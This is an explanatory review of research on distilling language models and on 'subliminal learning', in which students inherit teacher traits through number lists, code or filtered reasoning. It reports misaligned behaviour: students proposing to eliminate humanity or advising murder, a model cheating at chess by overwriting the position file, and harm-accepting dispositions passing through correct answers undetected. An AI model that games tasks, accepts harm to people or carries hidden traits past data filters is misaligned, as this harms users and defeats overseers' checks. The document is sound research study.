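A well-calibrated model expresses as much confidence as its accuracy justifies. The ChatGPT imitators acquired an authoritative tone while their factual accuracy fell, which must have made the tone a worse guide to the facts. Expressions of doubt can also disappear, as in the studies of teachers with privileged information cited in *TeachBack*. Both findings concern wording, not how closely a student's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so they don't establish whether a student can inherit a teacher's good calibration.

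People also read a chain of thought as an explanation of the answer, but it can contribute to the answer and still omit something that influenced it. The student's written steps do contribute, since training on final solutions alone gave 49.5% accuracy instead of 66.3%. But if a teacher tends to agree with opinions in the question and never mentions this in its reasoning, the student is trained to reproduce both the agreement and the reasoning that omits it. The loss in sequence distillation doesn't compare the text with the computation behind it, in the teacher or in the student. We should therefore expect the student to learn the form of an explanation, but the explanation may not be true. This matters most for reasoning that might reveal an intention, which a later section discusses.

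### What students lose

Training on chains of thought can weaken other abilities. The 32B model trained on 17,000 QwQ solutions scored 33.0% on school mathematics in several languages, down from 42.3% before training, and a student of R1 fell to 33.7%. QwQ scored 19.1%, so its student may have inherited part of the weakness, or may have lost some skill in other languages during fine-tuning. The student inherited much less of QwQ's difficulty in following instructions, scoring 75.8%, compared with 42.5% for QwQ and 78.7% for the original model.

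Standard tests can miss such losses. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgement. They suggest that the transfer set contains few examples of either, and that a small student favours the most frequent patterns. They test a repair that adjusts the student towards preferred answers while penalising changes to its other behaviour. In students of the GPT-2 family, this improved a measure of ethical preference by 5.3% to 8.6% and one of truthfulness by 1.6% to 4.8%, and made text prediction at most 1.6% worse. These figures don't measure how much the students had lost through distillation, and the students weren't reasoning models.

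Some safeguards are outside the teacher model. In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, and a separate system that reviews conversations reduced this to 8.5%. Distillation copies only what the model writes, so anyone who runs a student of R1 has to add a review system themselves.

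## Can a trait pass through training data that never mentions it?

The reasoning habits in the previous section were visible in the teacher's text. A student that writes "wait" has read many solutions containing that word. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can also acquire a trait from text in which nobody can find it. For example, a student can pick up its teacher's fondness for owls from lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. An expanded version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026.

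### Owls in lists of numbers

The teacher and student started as the same language model. To make the teacher, the researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, to tell the model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers and kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384". To make the student, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, and they asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

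In tests with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026). Students of a control teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on any numbers could change how a model answers questions about animals.

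Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and the control student did so in 2.9%. The cat teacher's student chose it in 91.1%, about as often as the teacher did.

The student may have acquired more a tendency to produce a certain word than a preference. In the online discussion of the work by Cloud and colleagues, one reader who reproduced the owl result found that the student also named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. But this effect is small, and Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that the animal's name became much more likely in answers to questions about preferences than in unrelated contexts.

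### Harmful teachers and ordinary work

A single word can't explain the next result, for which Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or malicious answers, after training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues recount that such narrow training can make a model endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that this teacher also wrote lists of numbers, from which the researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

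The students still became misaligned. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that a student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. It also advised a user who was tired of her husband to murder him.

Engineers don't normally distil models on lists of numbers, so Cloud and colleagues also tried more realistic data. They found that preferences also passed through computer code. In another experiment, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with a correct answer and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. The student trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of several aligned control teachers did not. This procedure is close to how engineers distil reasoning models, except that they usually check only the answers.

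Askin and colleagues independently found that misalignment passes through harmless-looking data. The effect was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities than when it learned only from the text.

### Could the data have contained hints?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the data had been inadequately filtered. Cloud and colleagues had looked for hints of the traits by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

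Training a different model on the same data is a better test for hidden hints than searching the data, because a search can miss them. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. If the number lists had contained a meaningful reference to owls, Qwen should have been able to pick up the preference from it too.

Differences in how models divide numbers into tokens can't explain every failure to pass on a trait, because Cloud and colleagues also saw no transfer among three sizes of GPT-4.1 (the full model, mini and nano), which all divide text the same way. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The Nature version gives the condition for transfer as the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models. Tang and colleagues have since found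 transfer, usually weaker, between models with different starting weights. The next section covers this dispute.

Two further results suggest that the meaning of the data doesn't carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. If the preference had passed through the text's meaning, the second figure should have been much lower.

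### Why the first step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The proof is short when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

The teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. A small change, d, gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each output on the transfer inputs changes with each weight.

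1. The teacher's outputs on the transfer inputs differ from the student's by approximately Jd.
2. The student's loss is half the squared length of this difference. Its gradient is −JᵀJd, so the first step changes the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number, the step size.
3. To compare this step with the teacher's change, take their product: d·s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it.

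Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step d = −ε∇L on some loss L, where ε is the step size. The student's step s then changes L by about ∇L·s = −(η/ε)‖Jd‖², which is zero or negative. In an example from Cloud and colleagues, the teacher trains on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". The student's loss on this sentence should also fall after its step, although the sentence is nowhere in its training data.

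We can check this with the earlier two-weight example, where the student started at (0, 0.5), the teacher had weights (2, −1), and the transfer points were (1, 0) and (2, 0). Here d is (2, −1.5), and Jd is (2, 4), whose squared length is 20. The step is η times (10, 0), and its dot product with d is 20η, as the formula predicts. But at the point (1, 3), the student's score was already higher than the teacher's, and this step raises it further. The guarantee covers only the loss that produced the teacher's change, so the student's answers to other inputs can still move away from the teacher's.

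The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. A student that started from different parameters would have a different Jacobian, and its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so the product could be positive or negative.

The theorem also covers a narrower case than the experiments. It assumes that the teacher and student each take a single training step, that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly instead of learning from sampled text, and that nobody filters the data. It further assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher had the original weights and an extra instruction.

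This last difference may not matter much. Cloud and colleagues got the same effect with teachers fine-tuned to favor an animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, which is equivalent to changing a layer's biases.

In the online discussion, a commenter objected that "never away" is a weak guarantee. In a network with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the theorem could hold with practically no transfer. One of the researchers agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone, but replied that it rules out half of the possible outcomes and that its formula gives the size of the effect if you can compute Jd. I think both are right. The theorem explains the direction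 of the effect, but we need experiments to find out whether it is large enough to matter.

### When the step carries nothing

The product is zero only when Jd = 0, meaning the trait doesn't change the outputs on the transfer inputs, at least for small changes in the weights. The student's first step then picks up none of the trait. In the two-weight example, this would happen if the teacher differed from the student only in the second weight, since the second input is zero at both transfer points.

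The same is true if the teacher has changed in other ways too. Suppose d = a + b, where a is a new skill and b is the trait, and only the skill affects the outputs, so Jb = 0. The student's step is then ηJᵀJa. Its dot product with b is η(Ja)·(Jb) = 0, so the student moves towards the skill but not along b.

However, unchanged outputs are a much stricter condition than unchanged answers. If a trait raises the probability of some number from 30.0% to 30.1%, no reader will notice the change in a list of numbers, but a student that matches the teacher's probabilities is trained on it. Cloud and colleagues regard a change of exactly zero as contrived and don't expect it in practice.

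The product can still be close to zero for some traits. It depends on the square of Jd, so a trait that changes the outputs a tenth as much gets a hundredth of the push. Small changes are even harder to learn from sampled text. It would take about 210,000 draws to bring the standard error down to the difference between 30.0% and 30.1%. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a tendency to answer certain prompts in French using 90,000 lists of numbers when the student matched the teacher's probabilities. For a student that learned only from sampled numbers, they used 4.5 million lists.

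The choice of transfer inputs also affects how strongly students inherit a trait. Li and colleagues kept the cat teacher and the training procedure fixed and changed only the prompts. Students chose the cat 90.8% of the time after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, compared with 3.2% without a biased teacher. The researchers suggest that random inputs use more of the network, so changes made for one purpose are more likely to affect the outputs. They tested only one trait in one model, but even the medical questions produced a rate well above that of students without a biased teacher.

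### Learning digits without seeing any

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) used the same design and describe it in detail in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that stand for nothing. Training the teacher on labelled digits uses only the digit outputs, but it also changes the auxiliary outputs because they depend on the same hidden layers.

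The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 runs, Kitkana and Arora's students still classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. Hinton and colleagues' student also learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one, but it learned from the teacher's probabilities for 3.

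Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a network with one hidden layer and changed the conditions one at a time.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Not distilled | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same start, training only the auxiliary output layer | 8.4% |

The trait passed through the hidden layer, which both sets of outputs use. The student's digit output layer kept its random starting weights, which probably explains why starting from the same weights as the teacher mattered so much. The teacher's hidden layer had learned features that worked with digit weights trained from those same random values. As the student's hidden layer became more like the teacher's, the student's untrained digit weights could use those features too.

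### Does the argument hold over many steps?

The theorem covers only the first step. That step changes the student's weights and Jacobian, so later steps could in principle undo the progress. Kitkana and Arora therefore computed two gradients throughout training, one for matching the auxiliary outputs and one for classifying real digits. If their dot product is positive, a step that improves the match also improves digit classification.

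The dot product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but the gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. The student apparently learned to classify digits through many updates that each helped very slightly.

To test whether these pushes caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed them. Whenever the two gradients had a positive product, they replaced the matching gradient g with

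g − (g·t / ‖t‖²) t

where t is the digit gradient. This subtracts exactly the part of g that would have helped with digits. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore imitate the teacher equally well on the transfer set, and only one of them acquire its trait.

The test somewhat overstates the case, because it removed the pushes toward the trait but left the pushes away from it on the other 22% of steps. A fairer test would have removed both. Kitkana and Arora caution that their findings may not generalise to settings where higher-order effects, such as the curvature of the loss, matter more than the gradients. Their method isn't a practical defence, since computing t requires knowing the trait and having data to measure it.

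Li and colleagues extended the derivation to many steps. They split each change in the student's digit outputs into a part that can't point away from the teacher's learning, a part caused by drift in the Jacobians, and interference from the teacher's other training examples. The last two can be larger on any one step. Li and colleagues argue that these average out while the first accumulates, but they assume the averaging rather than prove it. In their digit experiment, though, the student's steps kept a small positive component towards better classification when it shared the teacher's starting weights, and almost none when it didn't.

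### Beyond favourite animals

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and leave open how more complex traits might pass from teacher to student. They failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and one of them predicted that a password of arbitrary length wouldn't pass either. A preference for owls may only require strengthening something the model can already do, whereas a password is new information.

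Dubiński and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, tested whether new skills transfer this way. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turned four integers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this well. It then continued word lists and answered general instructions, and the team removed all digits and task-related words from its responses.

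A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on this text explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A linear formula fitted to the teacher's training examples explained 27%, so the student had learned part of the pattern that the formula missed. A student trained only on the sampled text explained none of the variation, but it learned to answer with four integers, which the original model almost never did. Students of teachers trained on two other random networks showed weaker effects.

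The table gives results for two other traits. The letter-counting students learned from the teacher's written answers to unrelated instructions, and the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers.

| | Original model | Control students | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| The same, training only the attention layers | 27.3% | – | 59.8% | 95.2% |
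| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 7.3% or less | 58.3% | 100% |

In the chess task, the model plays against a strong program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the position. The researchers made the teacher cheat by adding a vector to its activations. The teacher won 90.6% of its games, and its students won 43.2%. Results from one group of control students, who learned from teachers with random vectors of the same strength, showed that disrupting the teacher isn't enough to produce a student that cheats.

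These results show that subliminal learning isn't limited to favourite animals, although every student fell well short of its teacher. Training only the attention layers strengthened transfer, but engineers don't normally restrict distillation this way. The base model still mattered. Letter counting didn't pass from the Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, even though direct training on the task raised the same model to 80.9%.

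## What carries such a trait, and when does the transfer fail?

The theorem about shared starting weights gives the direction of a student's first step, but it doesn't show what in a list of numbers carries a preference for owls or which attempts at transfer will fail. Researchers have looked for the carrier in both the numbers and the models' internal activations.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

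A language model gets its next-token probabilities from scores (logits), which it computes by comparing one internal vector, with a few thousand entries, to every token in a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000. The vector has too few entries to adjust every score independently, so raising one token's score also raises those of others with unrelated meanings. Zur and colleagues argued in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that a teacher's preferences get into number lists this way. In their main example, as recounted in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and prompting a model with "087" could make it favour owls. A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to favour owls.

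Transfer doesn't need these entangled tokens, however. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from the training data in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), and students still acquired the preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also found little evidence that entangled tokens explain transfer. They measured how much a teacher with one trait raised its student's probability of naming each of 30 traits. Across 12 settings, two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations with these increases of between −0.13 and 0.44, mostly near zero. A measure of how similarly two traits shifted the probabilities of all the numbers correlated more strongly, at 0.28 to 0.72.

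Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that divergence tokens carry the trait. These are the rare positions in a text where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. After "285, 5", for example, a cat-loving teacher might continue with a 7 and an owl-loving one with a 3, although they agree on nearly every other digit. The proposal was tested by masking these positions, or leaving them out of the student's loss. Amjith and colleagues write that masking removed most of the transfer, while Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it removed all of it.

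In some models, much of the signal is simply how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies for a biased teacher, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Students trained on these lists showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Pythia teachers wrote barely more than one number per answer, so drawing numbers independently destroyed little order.

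### A single steering vector

Blank and colleagues object that divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how it changes the student. In their own account, the student learns a steering vector. They define the teacher's vector as

v_teacher = average over prompts x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

where h is the original model's activations at the point where its answer begins. The student's vector is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, both with the neutral instruction. As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the direction of the teacher's. For students of an unbiased teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

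The researchers tested whether the vectors cause the transfer by adding each one to a model without the trait and removing it from a model with the trait.

| | Added to a model without the trait | Removed from a model with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's vector, while it writes the numbers | Students acquire the trait | Students acquire almost none of it |
| Student's vector, while it answers questions | The original model shows the trait | Over half of the trait disappears |

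The vector is therefore largely sufficient and largely necessary for the cat preference, though adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model produced a weaker preference than fine-tuning did.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the original model named the animal when they added the teacher's vector, and how often a trained student named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.75. Adding the vector never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and these animals didn't transfer to students either. Adding the vector worked well for peacocks, but they transferred only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

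Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on 102 teachers that all preferred dogs, to different degrees. Transfer correlated at 0.80 with how well a teacher's vector steered the model, and at 0.86 with the strength of the teacher's own preference. Once they controlled for that strength, steering added almost nothing to the prediction of transfer. This suggests that part of the correlation for the 16 animals could come from some teachers having stronger preferences than others, though it doesn't refute that result, which compared different traits.

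A vector can pass through filtered data because it has side effects. Adding a "cat" direction makes a model talk about cats, and it also shifts the probabilities of unrelated digits in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering out mentions of cats leaves these digits in the data. A student built on the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In another model, the direction for cats has different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector helped it predict its own biased numbers, whereas steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

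Each example contributes very little. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each list by how much more probable the trait instruction made it than neutral instructions did. For a teacher's own lists, the average score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative. A single list's score barely predicted how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score correlated with its student's movement at 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging would raise a correlation anyway, but the result fits the small digit network of the previous section, where many tiny effects added up.

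The vector may carry something closer to a topic than a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. But the teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

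### Low-rank fine-tuning and matching prompts

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix and freezes the rest:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is the original matrix, α is a scaling factor, and r is the rank. The matrix A has r rows and B has r columns, so their product can change the layer's output in only r independent directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 addition has 65,536.

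Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Qwen2.5-7B acquired a preference for cats best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles best at rank 64. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

In these experiments, the system prompt in testing also had to match the one in training for the trait to transfer. The table gives the results at rank 32, showing how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf.

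| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty prompt | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The mismatched figures in each column are nearly the same whichever prompt the student trained with. They probably reflect the test prompt, which would mean that almost none of the trait appears when the test prompt differs from the training prompt.

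Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA weights on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which restored most of the preference for cats and eagles. Switching the weights off at that word alone removed nearly all of it. The student had apparently learned to add a signal whenever it processed a word present throughout training. This is compatible with the steering vector account, especially since one direction of the matrix BA was enough to produce most of the effect at ranks below 64. The two accounts differ mainly in how widely the vector applies.

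### The dispute over full fine-tuning

The peak at middle ranks came from the choice of learning rate. Lawrence Feng's post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) points out that Nief and colleagues used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger rates when α equals r. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and low ranks transferred the trait best. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later used the same model to train students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

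Full fine-tuning does transfer preferences when there is enough data. In Feng's experiments with owls and dogs, students at every LoRA rank acquired the trait from 250,000 lists, and fully fine-tuned students approached the LoRA students' level as their data grew towards a million lists. Repeating a smaller dataset was a poor substitute for more data. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 lists never matched students trained twice on 25,800.

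Feng and colleagues attribute all this to regularisation, meaning anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its data. A student with many free weights can learn the digit patterns one by one. A restricted student needs a simple change that accounts for many of them, and the teacher's trait may be the simplest one available. They tested this by penalising large weight changes. Without the penalty, a rank-256 student barely acquired the cat preference from 10,000 lists, but with it the student acquired the preference at least about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student. Keeping weight changes small during fine-tuning should therefore make hidden traits more likely to transfer, at least for simple traits like these.

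Transfer also depends on the optimiser. Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M on 10,000 lists. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the trait did not transfer at any learning rate they tried. It did transfer with plain gradient descent, but in the students that acquired it, average loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats. Even a 1-nat rise means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of 2.7.

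So full fine-tuning doesn't prevent transfer in principle. The negative results agree well for one common case, AdamW with about 10,000 examples from a prompted or fine-tuned teacher. Studies still disagree about plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found that transfer failed even with LoRA, and they couldn't reproduce another team's success. Tang and colleagues achieved transfer with LoRA by using a learning rate several hundred times larger than AdamW's. Learning rates that were too low may therefore explain some of the failures, though Tang and colleagues used a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues add that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the strong original results on GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA.

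### The dispute over shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues saw reliable transfer only when the teacher and student had the same or closely related base models. Tang and colleagues tested this with families of small models whose training history they could control. They counted a run as a success only if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. The gains below are in percentage points over a matched control, and the medians cover only successful runs.

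| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
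| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer does occur between different models, but it is usually tiny. In the fourth row, 5,010 runs succeeded, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Among successful runs, the median gain fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when both the initial weights and the data order differed, and four fifths of the runs in that group failed. The largest gains between Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

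"Initial weights" here means the random values before pretraining. The theorem concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning, so only the same-model rows meet its condition. Sharing the random values still helped traits transfer in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the training text. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original initial weights and data order, traits passed between the retrained model and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders.

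The original negative results don't contradict these. Anthropic's summary of that work describes about five or more runs for each pair of models, each run with a different animal, and so few runs could easily miss a gain of one or two points. The usual test also hides small effects. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily, but a count of favourite animals would have shown nothing for about a thousand steps, because the sampling method discards unlikely tokens and the student almost never said "cat".

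On-policy distillation can pass a trait between different models. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text that didn't mention animals and match the teacher's probabilities on it. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, a teacher that prefers bears also gives the word "bear" a higher probability, and these students trained on that probability directly. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer within the same model dropped sharply but didn't vanish. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, almost none survived a similar removal. Much of the transfer between different models in this setting is therefore ordinary learning about a word that was filtered from the text but not from the teacher's probabilities.

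Transfer can also fail because of the teacher alone or the student alone. Teachers made from early Pythia pretraining checkpoints acquired a nearly perfect preference for their target animal but hardly passed it on, and transfer rose sharply only at later checkpoints. Numbers from a teacher made at step 85,000 transferred the preference better to students from later steps than to students from the same step. A trait that fails to pass between two copies of one model might still pass to a different model.

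### What more data does

More data makes the trait stronger and more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, compared each student with one trained on an unbiased teacher's data. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal increased more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of 16 cases. A teacher's preference for tigers might become a student's preference for lions. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favorite showed the largest increase in 14 of 16 cases. The pattern was the same when the total number of training rows stayed at 60,000 and only the number of unique rows varied, so longer training wasn't the cause.

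This helps explain a result from Zhao and Zhong, who mostly used 10,000 examples. In 75% of their 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that favored emerald, for instance, could raise "green" more than "emerald". A small trial can therefore mislead anyone checking a data set, because the student may show a vague or harmless version of a trait that becomes precise at full scale. Dong and colleagues also tested a teacher with an "evil" system prompt, whose students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

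### Transfer through a judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student trains on the teacher's text or its token probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead used the teacher only as a judge that gives each answer a single score. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the student's original model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it. Training then favoured lists that scored above the average for their prompt, as in DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning.

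Each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred another animal, such as tigers instead of elephants. To a first approximation, one training step changes the difference between the two students' preferences by the covariance, across attempts, of two quantities: how much more the elephant judge favours an attempt than the tiger judge does, and how much writing such attempts more often would move the student towards elephants. For example, the preference transfers if the elephant judge prefers larger numbers and learning to write larger numbers also makes the student slightly more likely to say "elephant". It doesn't transfer if the two quantities are uncorrelated, however biased the judge is.

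Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists were unsuitable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved reliably towards the judge's animal. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the successful combinations, the students' actual answers didn't measurably change.

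The judge's attitude again mattered less than its topic. Judges told to hate an animal instead of loving it largely kept the same preferences for number sizes, though fewer of them passed a preference on. When judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, students' answers showed some of that disposition. Judges built on the other student's model family also preferred some lists to others and changed the students' behaviour, but they favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

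## Do safe or harmful dispositions pass through ordinary task answers?

Lists of numbers are an unusual transfer set. Engineers normally distil a model on correct answers to useful questions, and the student often comes from a different model family. A preference for owls or cats hardly passes through numbers between families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a more serious trait, the willingness to accept harm to people to complete a task, passes under these ordinary conditions.

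### Two teachers with the same correct answers

Tang and Yen made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, using 22 short scenarios with two possible endings each. In one scenario, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury, and the model either delays the change until the risk is gone or treats two per cent as low enough to proceed. They trained the harm-avoiding teacher to give the cautious endings and the harm-accepting teacher to give the others. During training, they pushed each model's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn a preference strong enough to overcome the push.

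They measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which an AI system running some operation must either advance its goal at a stated risk to people or avoid the risk and make less progress toward the goal. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the risk. It was 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher, 56.3% for the harm-avoiding teacher and 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B.

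All the teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every version of the model had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on each teacher's first correct answer. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They also repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

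| Teachers and student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen to Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Mistral to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |
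| Mistral to Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |

The two Qwen teachers differed by 31 points, and their students by 15 to 28. The students included Granite, an IBM model not closely related to Qwen, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model. Retraining the Qwen2.5 and Granite students with two more random seeds gave gaps of 17 to 23 points, somewhat smaller than those in the table. The two teachers' students did not differ significantly in accuracy on new science questions, so a difference in ability doesn't explain the gap.

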